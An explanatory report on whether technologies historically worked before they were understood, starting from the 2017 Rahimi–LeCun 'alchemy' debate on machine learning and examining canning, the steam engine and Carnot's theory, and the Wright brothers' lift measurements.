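# Did Historical Capability Breakthroughs Come Before or After Theoretical Understanding?

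## What would it mean for a technology to work before it is understood?

Inventors have often built things that worked before anyone could explain why, and physicists have sometimes described a device on paper years before an engineer made one. Historians and economists have long argued over which order is more common. The argument reached artificial intelligence in December 2017, at the annual Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), where Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Benjamin Recht received the "test of time" award for an earlier paper.

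Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning "has become alchemy". Alchemists made real advances in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) noted in its account of the talk, but they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi saw the same mixture in work on neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the units' settings until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks could beat human Go players and recognise voices, but the people who built them often could not say why a network gave a particular answer. Rahimi thought this was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for health care or for systems that shape public debate. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, later agreed with Rahimi on this point.

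Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, posted a reply the next day, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the word "alchemy" insulting and, above all, wrong. Engineering artifacts, he wrote, "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He listed the lens and the telescope (before optics), the steam engine (before thermodynamics), the airplane (before aerodynamics), radio and data communication (before information theory) and the computer (before computer science). He argued that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and turn to a complex one only when it has practical importance. If that is right, a working device comes first because it gives theorists a reason to develop the theory.

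LeCun's grievance was that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well in many situations, because nobody could prove that their training would converge, that is, settle on a solution. Researchers had turned instead to methods that came with proofs. LeCun likened this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theory blog Windows on Theory, conceded much of this but argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, may do well to start where the view is clearest and work outwards.

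Rahimi answered within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*, writing that the problem was one of teaching rather than a lack of theory. Experts had built up intuitions from thousands of trials, while newcomers saw only entire models that somehow worked. Rahimi asked for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people pass on their insights, and agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they speed the field up and fix immediate problems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, a follow-up post on behalf of both prize-winners, Recht (2017) put experiments ahead of mathematics. By rigor he meant mainly controlled experiments, like those a physicist runs on a complicated system, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. Neither of them wanted invention to slow down. LeCun did not object to simple theorems, but doubted that there would be many specific to neural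 networks, much as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

Yiran Chen, a researcher at Duke University, told Synced that the two positions hardly conflicted, since one man was saying that an explanation was missing and the other that the methods solved problems without one. That seems right. But later papers have repeated LeCun's historical claim. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make it about steam and flight while arguing that a theory of neural networks is now on its way. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and treats use before understanding as the rule in engineering.

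LeCun's five examples, chosen to defend a position, cannot establish "almost always". In his blog post *Which came first, science or engineering?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman answers that it depends on the example, and he offers the atomic bomb as a case where the science came first. The order also depends on which theory one pairs with each artifact on LeCun's list. Radio, for example, came before information theory but after the theory of electromagnetic waves.

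### Three things that people call understanding

In this report, a working capability is a device, drug or system that reliably does something new, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Whether it came "before understanding" depends on what the inventor, or anyone else, is supposed to have understood, and "understanding" can mean at least three different things.

*Enabling knowledge* is the facts or partial science without which nobody could have built the first working version of a technology. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has given the fullest account of it. In *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, he writes that every technique has a minimum "epistemic base", the least a society must know about nature before someone can invent the technique. Sometimes the base is almost empty. People find a procedure by accident or by trial and error, testing variants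 without a theory to predict which will work, and all they know about the procedure is that it works. Other techniques require more knowledge. Mokyr finds it hard to imagine any society stumbling on magnetic resonance imaging without some idea of why it should work.

Two of Mokyr's qualifications matter for dating inventions. First, the knowledge behind a technique need not be true. People drained swamps to get rid of the "bad air" they blamed for malaria, and the draining helped even though mosquitoes carry the disease. Second, enabling knowledge does not guarantee an invention, so a technique can become possible generations before anyone uses it.

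An *empirical regularity* is a measured pattern that predicts well but that nobody has derived from anything deeper. Gaurav Sood, whose remarks on machine learning prompted Gelman's post, gives the example of people who could predict the seasons and the phases of the moon before they knew how the solar system worked. Sailors' records of trade winds and tides are another example. Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, counts them as useful knowledge in the full sense, even though they were hardly science. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, the best-known regularities are scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a network's error to its size, data and computing power. Simon and colleagues class them with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Without a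 deeper explanation, nobody can be sure where a regularity stops holding.

An *explanatory theory* derives how a thing behaves from more basic principles and predicts what will happen in cases nobody has tried. Newton's theory of gravity explained why planets move in ellipses, as Kepler's laws described, and it also applied to comets and to objects thrown on Earth, which Kepler's laws did not cover.

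The categories overlap. A chart of the trade winds records an empirical regularity, but it is also enabling knowledge for a merchant planning a route. Much of the enabling knowledge for the atomic bomb was explanatory theory. Still, the distinctions clarify much of the 2017 dispute. Rahimi and Recht wanted more well-tested regularities and small results that others could build on. LeCun mostly argued against requiring explanatory theory before use, which they had not asked for.

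### One history, several dates

Any invention has at least three dates: when the enabling knowledge became available, when the first version worked, and when someone explained why it worked. People who compare the first two dates tend to conclude that science led to the technology, while those who compare the last two conclude that the technology came before the science, and both can be right about the same machine.

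Preserved food is an everyday example. In 1765 the Italian priest Lazzaro Spallanzani heated meat extracts and other foods for an hour in closed glass flasks and found that they kept for many weeks. He believed that something invisible in the air spoiled food and that heat killed it, but he did not pursue the matter further, according to *The Story of Canned Foods (1873)*, a popular history that a food blog reposted in 2014. Thirty years later the French confectioner Nicolas Appert took up the same problem as a tradesman. He reasoned that a method that preserved wine might also preserve food, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Canning Knew His Process Worked*, and then experimented for about fourteen years.

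The resulting recipe is short. In *The Art of Preserving All Kinds of Animal and Vegetable Substances*, Appert tells the reader to put the food in strong glass bottles, cork them very carefully, and stand them in boiling water for a time that depends on the food. Late in 1803, naval health officers at Brest opened bottles that had spent three months in the anchorage and found the broth good and the peas as fresh as if just picked. In January 1810, the French government awarded Appert 12,000 francs on condition that he publish.

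Appert told his readers that his method of preserving food was "not a vain theory" and credited it to forty-five years of experience in pantries, breweries and confectioners' shops. He did offer an explanation of sorts, though it didn't involve microbes. He thought fire changed how the constituents of food were combined and held back their natural tendency to decompose, provided that no air got in. According to an MIT News history of food research at the university, for nearly fifty years no one was sure why the technique worked, until Louis Pasteur showed that microorganisms spoil food and that heat kills them.

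Even after Pasteur's result, heated cans sometimes spoiled. In 1895 the William Underwood Company, a Boston canning firm, still had cans that swelled and spoiled after heating. William Lyman Underwood, the founder's grandson, took the problem to the biologist Samuel Prescott at MIT. Working with canned clams, they traced the spoilage to bacteria whose spores survived the standard treatment but died after ten minutes at 250 degrees Fahrenheit (121 degrees Celsius). Every point inside the can had to reach the right temperature for long enough, so they put thermometers in different parts of it. They then worked out safe treatments for peas, corn, sardines and other foods, based on an understanding of what the heating had to achieve rather than the trial and error Appert had used.

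So canning worked for about half a century before anyone properly explained it, although a scientist had demonstrated the principle thirty years before Appert began. It is uncertain whether that demonstration enabled Appert's work. *The Story of Canned Foods* says only that he may have known of it. Appert himself wrote that no author, ancient or modern, had so much as hinted at his principle, but he sold preserved food under his own name and so had a reason to say this. He plainly did need craft knowledge of glass, corks and how long things keep. Canning is therefore a sound example of capability before explanatory theory, but a poor example of capability without prior knowledge. People who cite such cases often treat the two as the same.

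### The linear model and its reverse

LeCun's claim reverses an older account of innovation, which scholars call the linear model. In that model, basic science discovers principles, applied science finds uses for them, and industry turns the results into products. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 column on the alchemy dispute, describes this as knowledge flowing downstream and connects it with Abraham Flexner's 1939 essay in praise of "useless" research. The column's example is general relativity, which Einstein worked out from abstract principles and without which a phone's satellite positioning would drift by about seven miles a day. The column also gives cases where knowledge flowed in the opposite direction. Shipbuilders, for example, improved hulls by experience for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the nineteenth century.

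The linear model tends to treat enabling knowledge and explanatory theory as one thing that comes before the product. The uphill version puts theory afterwards and tends to leave out that the builder had to know something first. Mokyr separates "propositional" knowledge, of what nature is like, from "prescriptive" knowledge, of how to do things, and argues that lasting economic growth began when each started to feed the other. He describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy" and "mining without geology". It produced many fine inventions, but improvement petered out because people knew too little about why the inventions worked. LeCun offers the steam engine as a case of practice before theory, but the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written for the general public when Mokyr won, uses it to illustrate the exchange between the two kinds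 of knowledge, because new insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums led to improvements in the engine.

For AI, the order affects how much notice people will get of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Advance warning* here means the time between good public grounds for expecting a capability and its arrival. If explanatory theory usually comes before the working version, people who follow the theory can see a capability coming and prepare for it. If the theory usually comes afterwards, people can only anticipate the first working version from enabling knowledge, empirical regularities, or watching cruder versions improve.

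## Did the steam engine come before the science behind it?

LeCun lists the steam engine among the machines that preceded their science, and he pairs it with thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. The dates support him on that pair. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and physicists had no sound account of how heat becomes work until about 1850. But the study of the vacuum and air pressure came several decades before Newcomen's engine, and historians disagree about whether he could have built it without that knowledge.

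### How Newcomen's engine worked

Steam did almost none of the pushing in Newcomen's engine. A heavy beam rocked on a pivot high above the ground. The rods of a mine pump hung from one end, and from the other hung a piston, which fitted into an upright cylinder with an open top. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, a history of the engine up to 1860, describes a cycle that comes down to four steps:

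1. The weight of the pump rods pulls their end of the beam down, which draws the piston up. Steam at about the pressure of the outside air flows from the boiler into the cylinder.
2. A valve shuts off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder. The steam condenses to a small amount of water and leaves a partial vacuum.
3. The air above the piston now has little beneath it to push against. It drives the piston down, the beam tips, and the pump rods rise with their load of water.
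4. Fresh steam enters, lets the piston rise again, and blows the spent water and any stray air out of the cylinder.

A rod hanging from the beam opened and closed the valves automatically. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* says the 1712 engine had a cylinder 21 inches across, made about 14 strokes a minute and developed about six horsepower. Its boiler was probably adapted from a brewer's kettle, which was good enough because the steam was barely above atmospheric pressure. Local craftsmen could build most of the other parts. The engine's main drawback was that it used a lot of fuel, because every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to reheat it.

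### Did Newcomen need the science of the vacuum?

In the early 1640s Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, made the first barometer and concluded that air has weight. He wrote that people live at the bottom of an ocean of air. Many scholars still thought a vacuum was impossible. Around 1650 Otto von Guericke built a pump that could empty the air from a vessel, and within a few years he was drawing the air from under a piston and using atmospheric pressure to lift heavy weights. In England Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke improved the air pump. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens tried exploding gunpowder under a piston to drive the air out without a pump, but the powder left a residue that soon spoiled the effect.

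Denis Papin, who had worked for both Huygens and Boyle, replaced the gunpowder with steam. In 1690 he published a design for a tube with a piston and a little water in it. Heating the tube turned the water to steam, which raised the piston until a catch held it. When the tube cooled and someone released the catch, the atmosphere drove the piston down and raised a weight over a pulley. The device was no use as an engine because it could not repeat the stroke by itself. Newcomen made the steam in a separate boiler and sprayed cold water inside the cylinder. Ferguson estimates that the spray allowed 12 or 14 strokes a minute, compared with three or four if the cylinder had been cooled from outside. The idea for the spray may have come from an accident. The Swedish engineer Mårten Triewald, who knew Newcomen's engines well, reported that water from a cooling jacket leaked into an experimental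 cylinder and the piston came down hard enough to smash the bottom out.

Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, argues that the steam engine depended on earlier science because it worked by creating a vacuum inside a cylinder. Many earlier craftsmen were as gifted as Newcomen. Cohen's example is the huge water clock that Su Song built in eleventh-century China, whose makers seem skilled enough to have built a mining engine. They lacked the idea of deliberately creating an empty space so that air pressing into it could do work. That idea runs against common sense, and Cohen argues that nobody reached it without the new experimental science of the seventeenth century. The science was not sufficient in Cohen's account, since Papin's sketch was a solution only in theory and artisans needed years of trial and error to turn it into a practical machine. Ferguson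 calls the air-pressure research "an indispensable prerequisite", and the historian Harry Kitsikopoulos also considers it necessary.

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, used to tell the story this way but now doubts it. In 1615, almost thirty years before Torricelli's barometer, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain that ran on sunlight. Copper vessels partly filled with water warmed by day, and the expanding air pushed the water out. At night the vessels cooled and drew more water up from a cistern below. The atmosphere did that lifting, but de Caus did not know that air had weight. He thought nature abhorred a vacuum so strongly that water would rise to prevent one. Thomas Savery's steam pump, patented in 1698, worked in much the same way. It condensed steam in a vessel to suck water up, then let in more steam to force the water higher. Howes thinks someone could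 have developed Savery's pump from this older tradition, and then something like Newcomen's engine from the pump, without Torricelli or anyone who followed him.

The first half of that route is plausible. Even Ferguson traces Savery's pump to de Caus and other makers of steam fountains, and calls it a "wholly different line of development" from the one that led to Newcomen. De Caus also illustrates Mokyr's point that enabling knowledge need not be true. The second half is harder to believe. Savery's pump had no piston, and its suction could lift water only 20 or 30 feet. To get from there to Newcomen's engine, somebody had to see that the same effect could drive a piston and pull on a rod of any length, and had to have reason to think the pull would be strong enough to justify ten years' work. The idea that nature abhors a vacuum gives no figure for that pull, but the barometer gives one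 of about fifteen pounds on every square inch. Because that pressure is nearly constant, a builder can work out how wide a cylinder a given pump needs. By 1721 the engineer Henry Beighton had published a table of such sizes in an almanac called the *Ladies' Diary*. So the science was very probably necessary for the way the engine was invented, but Howes has shown that it is much harder to rule out every other way.

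How much of the science Newcomen knew is uncertain. Triewald credited the engine to God, acting through "ignorant folk" without a university certificate, and the lecturer John Desaguliers attributed almost every improvement to chance. Ferguson thinks both men were vain and trusts neither on this point. Crawford (2018), in a blog post on inventors and scientists, says that Newcomen corresponded with Hooke, who advised him in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum alone. This claim is too definite, because more recent research into Newcomen's personal connections has found potential links to Hooke, Papin and Christopher Kirkby, an authority on mine pumps, but no proof that he learned the principle from any of them. He could have learned it without a correspondent, since Papin's design had been in print since 1690.

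### Watt and latent heat

James Watt made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, and in 1763 he began repairing the university's small model of a Newcomen engine. It burned far too much fuel, and he set out to learn why. He first tried modest changes, such as a wooden cylinder and a carefully measured spray of water. From these he learned that keeping the cylinder hot saved steam, but some of the cold spray then boiled in the near-vacuum and spoiled it. Cooling the cylinder enough to get a good vacuum wasted much of the next charge of steam on reheating the metal. In 1765 he realized that the steam could condense in a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

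Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, had recently worked out the doctrine of latent heat, which holds that water absorbs a large amount of heat in turning to steam, without getting any hotter, and gives it back when the steam condenses. Crawford holds that this understanding "led directly" to the separate condenser. In Watt's own account, which Crawford quotes, Watt first measured how much cold water a given weight of steam could bring to the boil. He was surprised to find that it was about six times the steam's weight, and only then went to Black, who explained it. Late in life Watt wrote that the theory had not suggested his improvements, though Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him. Black's doctrine did explain why wasting steam wasted so much heat. The dilemma itself depended on another piece of Glasgow science, William Cullen's finding that water boils at a lower temperature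 when the pressure drops. Watt knew of it and repeated the experiments himself.

Watt owed a good deal to university science, which gave him measured facts and careful method but not a theory of how heat produces work. Scientific progress also didn't determine when his engine arrived. The first full-size engines ran in 1776, eleven years after he had the idea, and they depended heavily on a new machine for boring cylinders accurately, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson had developed in 1774.

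### Eighty years of better engines

Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. Nuvolari has collected the figures.

| Engine | Date | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average | 1769 | 5.6 |
| Newcomen engine as improved by John Smeaton | 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt pumping engine, early | late 1770s | 18 |
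| Watt pumping engine, mature design | by about 1790 | 26 |
| Cornish engines, average and best | 1821 | 28 and 47 |
| Cornish engines, average and best | early 1840s | over 50 and over 100 |

Engines in daily use often fell short of the best figures for their type. Two Watt engines tested at a Scottish lead mine in 1791 reached 20.5 and 22.2 million.

Smeaton, a civil engineer, made his improvement by building an experimental engine and changing one part at a time. Watt's gain came from the separate condenser. The later gains came from Cornwall, where the copper and tin mines were deep and all coal arrived by sea. Watt's patent held back other engineers there until it expired in 1800. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, with the design and duty of each engine, so everyone could see which did best. The following year Richard Trevithick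 built an engine that used steam at well above atmospheric pressure. A valve cut off the supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. In the late 1820s Samuel Grose wrapped cylinders and pipes to keep the heat in, and the best duty rose past 60 million and then 80 million. Most of the other changes were so small that William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, found it hard to say who had made them or when.

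Nuvolari attributes the sharing to the fact that nobody could calculate in advance how a new design would perform. Engineers extrapolated from engines that already worked and tried small variations. They thought steam did its work by pressure, somewhat like the water in a water wheel, and that heat served only to make the steam. This view did not explain well why high-pressure engines used so much less coal.

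The Cornish figures slightly overstate the engines' performance because the reporters calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, which were not always full. Tests in the 1830s found that this caused an error of between 4 and 13.5 per cent. But mine owners could check the trend against their coal bills. John Taylor, who ran several mines, did so and found that the savings were real.

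Trial and error works badly when it is guided by a wrong theory, as another Cornish engineer, Arthur Woolf, found. In 1804 he patented an engine in which high-pressure steam pushed a piston in a small cylinder, then passed into a large cylinder and pushed a second piston. He chose the cylinder sizes using his own rule about how steam expands. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, a 2023 blog history, reports that under this rule steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the air, and steam at 30 pounds to thirty times. Boyle's law, then well over a century old, would have given him a factor of a little over two for the first case. Woolf therefore made the small cylinder far too small to supply enough steam to work the large one. He wrongly blamed leaking pistons and spent years correcting the design by experiment.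 In 1825 a Cornish mine tested one of his engines against a single-cylinder engine of similar size. Both did about 42 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, and since Woolf's cost more to build and maintain, Cornish engineers dropped the design.

A false theory also misled people who did not build engines. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. By then, Cornish engines had reportedly achieved nearly twice that. Palmer concluded that the reports must be wrong, since such engines would be "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform".

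### Carnot's argument

Sadi Carnot, a young French army officer, had published a much better way of finding the limit fourteen years earlier, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824). He knew the Cornish record, which French journals reprinted, and ended the book by citing the duty of 56 million that one of Woolf's engines had reached. Carnot accepted the usual view that heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. Unlike the engineers, who focused on steam pressure, he focused on temperature. He argued that caloric did work by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling from a height, and that the steam merely carried the caloric.

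From this, Carnot devised an ideal engine. Steam expands in contact with a hot body, then keeps expanding and cools after the hot body is removed. It is then compressed in contact with a cold body and, once that is removed, compressed further until it returns to its original state. Every step is reversible, so the same engine can use work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose a better engine could get more work from the same heat passing between the same two temperatures. It could run the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the hot body and still have work left over, indefinitely. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so no engine can outperform the ideal one, and the most work obtainable from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

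Almost nobody noticed Carnot's work. He was an outsider in French science, practical engineers found his ideal engine too abstract, and he died of cholera in 1832. Two years later Émile Clapeyron, a railway engineer, put Carnot's argument into calculus and drew the engine's cycle as a loop on a graph of pressure against volume, where the area inside the loop is the work done. His paper changed nothing in the workshops either. The graph had come from engine-building. In 1796 John Southern, one of Watt's employees, devised an instrument that traced this loop from a running engine, and the firm kept it secret for about thirty years.

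The argument also wrongly assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished. The engines of the time made this error hard to see. George Lee, a mill owner in Salford, compared the heat entering his Watt engine with the heat reaching the condenser and found them nearly equal. Nuvolari points out that the engine turned only about 2.5 per cent of its heat into work, too little for Lee's methods to detect. In the 1840s James Joule stirred water with a paddle wheel driven by a falling weight, measured the slight warming, and showed that work turns into heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, brought Carnot's book back to attention in 1848, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's theory with Joule's result. An engine converts part of its heat into work and must give up the rest to the cold body. Carnot's proof survives with one change. Coupling a better engine to a reversed ideal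 one would now carry heat from cold to hot with no other effect, which never happens, instead of creating work out of nothing.

The limit now has a simple form. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and gives it up at T_cold can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

1 − T_cold/T_hot

Both temperatures count from absolute zero, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).

### How close the old engines came

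With the formula, we can see how well the builders had done without it. If good coal releases 30 megajoules of heat per kilogram, the standard bushel of 84 pounds, or 38 kilograms, held about 1,140 megajoules. Watt's mature engine had a duty of 26 million foot-pounds, or about 35 megajoules of work per bushel, so it was about 3 per cent efficient. A Cornish engine with a duty of 100 million did 136 megajoules of work on the heavier Welsh bushel of 94 pounds, which held about 1,280 megajoules, so it was 10.6 per cent efficient. A rule of thumb that Nuvolari cites would put the Cornish engine at 15 per cent, but it assumes average coal, and Cornish engines burned better coal, measured by the heavier bushel.

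Watt's steam was at about 100 °C (373 K), and he wanted his condenser below 100 °F (311 K). Carnot's limit is therefore 1 − 311/373, or 17 per cent, and his engine reached a little under a fifth of it. Steam at the usual Cornish pressure, 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, is at about 140 °C (413 K). With an equally cold condenser the limit is 25 per cent, and the best Cornish engines reached about two-fifths of that. These shares are rough, because losses in the boiler and the pump lower the duty but are left out of Carnot's limit, and because the reported Cornish duties were somewhat too high.

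Efficiency more than tripled between the two engines, but the theoretical limit rose by only half. The rest of the gain came from wasting less heat, through insulation, better valves and fuller expansion of the steam. In 1824 Carnot advised heating the steam as much as possible, cooling it as much as possible, and letting it expand in between. Cornish engineers had already been doing most of this for a decade.

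### What the theory added

Macquorn Rankine, professor of engineering at Glasgow, did the most to bring the new science to engine-builders. In 1854 he stated Carnot's limit in ordinary arithmetic to a scientific meeting in Liverpool, and in 1859 he published a manual that applied thermodynamics to engines. He also worked out a more realistic ideal cycle that engineers could compare real engines against. Before this, they could use duty to rank two engines but not to tell how much either could still be improved.

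The clearest practical gain was the return of Woolf's two-cylinder design, by then known as the compound engine. When steam expands a long way in one cylinder, the metal cools with it, and the next charge of steam condenses on the cold walls before it has done any work. Splitting the expansion between two cylinders reduces the temperature swing in each. The benefit outweighs the extra complication only above about 60 pounds per square inch, and Cornish engines rarely ran at pressures that high. So the engineers who compared the designs in 1825 were testing in a range where compounding could not be the better choice, and, guided by steam pressure, they had no reason to look beyond that range.

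John Elder, a marine engineer in Glasgow, belonged to Rankine's circle and probably took his advice on keeping the cylinders hot. Elder and his partner patented a compound engine for ships in January 1853. Their customer, the Pacific Steam Navigation Company, had to send coal halfway round the world by sailing ship and was willing to tolerate early faults. After four years the company was satisfied that the *Valparaiso*, with Elder's engine, burned 25 per cent less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines. A typical ocean steamer of the mid-1860s still used about five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By about 1890, triple-expansion engines, with three stages at 160 pounds per square inch, could run on a pound and a half.

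Nuvolari stresses that thermodynamics gave the designers of these engines only broad directions. The exchange of heat between steam and cylinder wall was too complicated to calculate, and in 1910 the advice in a leading textbook was still to settle questions of pressure, speed and compounding by experiment.

A Cornish duty of 100 million equals just under two pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, so the best mine pumps of the 1840s were already most of the way to the efficiency of the marine engines of 1890. They achieved this with a slow, jerky stroke that suited a pump but would have been useless for turning a propeller. Ordinary ships' engines had been far less efficient, and the new understanding of heat saved the most coal in those engines.

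## Did aircraft fly before anyone could explain lift?

LeCun also lists the airplane, which he says came before aerodynamics. The dates support his claim. The Wright brothers made the first powered flights in December 1903, and British experts did not accept the modern theory of lift until about 1926. But the Wrights designed their wings and propellers from their own tables of measured forces, which they made after finding the published figures unreliable. And the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta had put forward the core of the modern theory in 1902, although the Wrights did not use it.

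### What was known before the Wrights

In 1799 the Englishman George Cayley sketched an aircraft with a fixed, curved wing, a horizontal tail and a vertical tail. People who imitated birds had tried to make wings provide both lift and thrust. Cayley used the wing for lift, a separate device for thrust, and the tail for balance and steering, so that an inventor could work on one problem at a time. He chose the wing's shape from tests on a whirling arm, a rotating beam that swings a surface through the air. In *The Wright Brothers*, an engineering study of their aircraft, Culick (2003) points out that Cayley never wrote equations for an aircraft's motion and so could not calculate how his machines would fly.

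Otto Lilienthal, a German mechanical engineer, made the first systematic measurements of lift and drag on a range of wing shapes and published them in 1889. He then built gliders and flew them, steering by swinging his body, until a crash killed him in 1896. Later designers could use his measurements to look up the lift of a curved wing at each angle to the wind.

They had no theory that could have replaced the table. Newton had analysed a thin fluid of separate particles that push on a surface when they strike it. Later writers derived from this the rule that the pressure on a tilted plate varies with the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At three degrees, the rule gives 0.0027 of the pressure on a plate that faces the wind squarely. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for a curved wing at the same angle, about two hundred times as much. By the Newtonian rule, a machine with the weight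 and speed of the Wrights' 1903 Flyer would need about two acres of wing. Air at these speeds bends before it reaches the wing and flows around it, instead of striking it as separate particles. Much of the lift comes from low pressure on the upper side, which the rule ignores.

Culick judged that by 1900 inventors had most of the basic knowledge they needed, including how to build light engines. The large gap was in how to control an aircraft. Nearly everyone was trying to build one that would steady itself, as a model airplane does. The Wrights wanted the pilot to balance the aircraft, so they let him twist the wings, which made one side meet the air at a steeper angle than the other and rise.

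### Two gliders that fell short

The Wrights sized their first gliders with an equation that was standard at the time:

L = k × S × V² × C_L

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force in pounds that a one-mile-per-hour wind exerts on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it. The lift coefficient, C_L, is the lift of a particular wing at a particular angle, divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. Engineers now define C_L slightly differently. The Wrights used 0.005 for k and took their values of C_L from Lilienthal.

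The 1900 glider was supposed to carry a man at an angle of three degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour. In Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of the brothers' own accounts, Wilbur reports that even in a 25-mile wind it had to tilt to nearly 20 degrees. For 1901 they almost doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and copied the curvature behind Lilienthal's table. A wind of 17 miles per hour should then have given:

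0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The calculated lift was enough for the glider and its pilot, together weighing 240 pounds. In practice, such a wind would not hold up the 100-pound glider alone. Wilbur put the actual lift at barely a third of the calculated amount.

Wilbur went through the possible errors one by one. The brothers tested two small surfaces, one airproofed and one not, and found no difference, which ruled out the cloth as the cause. Wilbur concluded that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, that Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20 per cent too high, and that Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent too high. He also thought that stacking one wing above another reduced lift somewhat. With the first three corrections, and the 0.0033 that the brothers later settled on for k, the equation gives about 81 pounds of lift, a third of the original figure. This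 is closer to the measured lift than we should expect from such rough data, especially with stacking left out, but it shows that ordinary errors in the data could account for the whole shortfall.

The coefficient was named after John Smeaton, the engineer who had improved Newcomen's engine, though other people had derived the figure of 0.005 from his work. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA, and the Wrights complained that recognized authorities differed by 50 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of a historian, quoted by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, that the 0.005 figure went unquestioned for almost 150 years. Some of the published values were good, but nobody had settled which ones. The modern value is 0.00326.

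### The wind tunnel

In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers began measuring lift themselves. They first tried a crude wind tunnel made from a soapbox. According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a history site, they then mounted a wheel horizontally on a bicycle and attached a small wing and a flat plate to its rim. As they pedalled, the lift of the wing pulled against the drag of the plate. Both tests suggested that Lilienthal's table was wrong, but neither was precise enough to produce a replacement.

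Their proper wind tunnel improved on the same comparison, using a balance that set the lift of a model wing against the force on a flat plate in the same airstream. Both forces depended equally on the wind speed and on Smeaton's coefficient, k, so these cancelled out and the balance gave the lift coefficient, C_L, directly. An error in k therefore could not affect the new tables. Wilbur worked out k separately, from the flights of the 1901 glider.

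The brothers made preliminary measurements of many shapes, then tabulated nearly 50 of them at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half. They chose shapes that varied in curvature, outline and thickness to show what caused the differences in the results. The pressure on a square plate seemed to be greater at 30 degrees than at 45, which looked absurd and contradicted everyone else's measurements. To check it, they built a weathervane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If the table was right, the vane could not rest pointing straight into the wind. A slight turn would leave one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41, and the greater pressure on the plate at 39 would push the vane further round until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. When they tested the vane, it turned as expected from the table.

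The tunnel also partly restored Lilienthal's reputation. According to NASA, the brothers found that his figures were correct for the wings he had tested, but not for wings of a very different outline. Nobody could yet work out the figures for one outline from those for another without new tests.

The Wrights' method was more systematic than trial and error. They tested small models, deliberately varied them, checked surprising results by independent means, and then calculated what a full-sized machine would do. But their tables came from measurement, not from theory. The empirical regularities they recorded made the 1902 glider possible, and its nearly one thousand flights that autumn confirmed the figures.

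### The 1903 Flyer

The Wright brothers hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but marine engineers had only empirical formulas after a century of using screw propellers. The brothers could not run a long series of trials, so they reasoned that a propeller blade is a wing that travels along a spiral, with its lift pointing forward. They could then look up the force on it in their tables. But a propeller also moves the air it works on, so every quantity depended on the others. They argued for months, and often each persuaded the other, so they kept arguing with their positions swapped. The propellers they finally designed, entirely by calculation, turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work. That was about a third more than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley, two rivals with far more money, had achieved.

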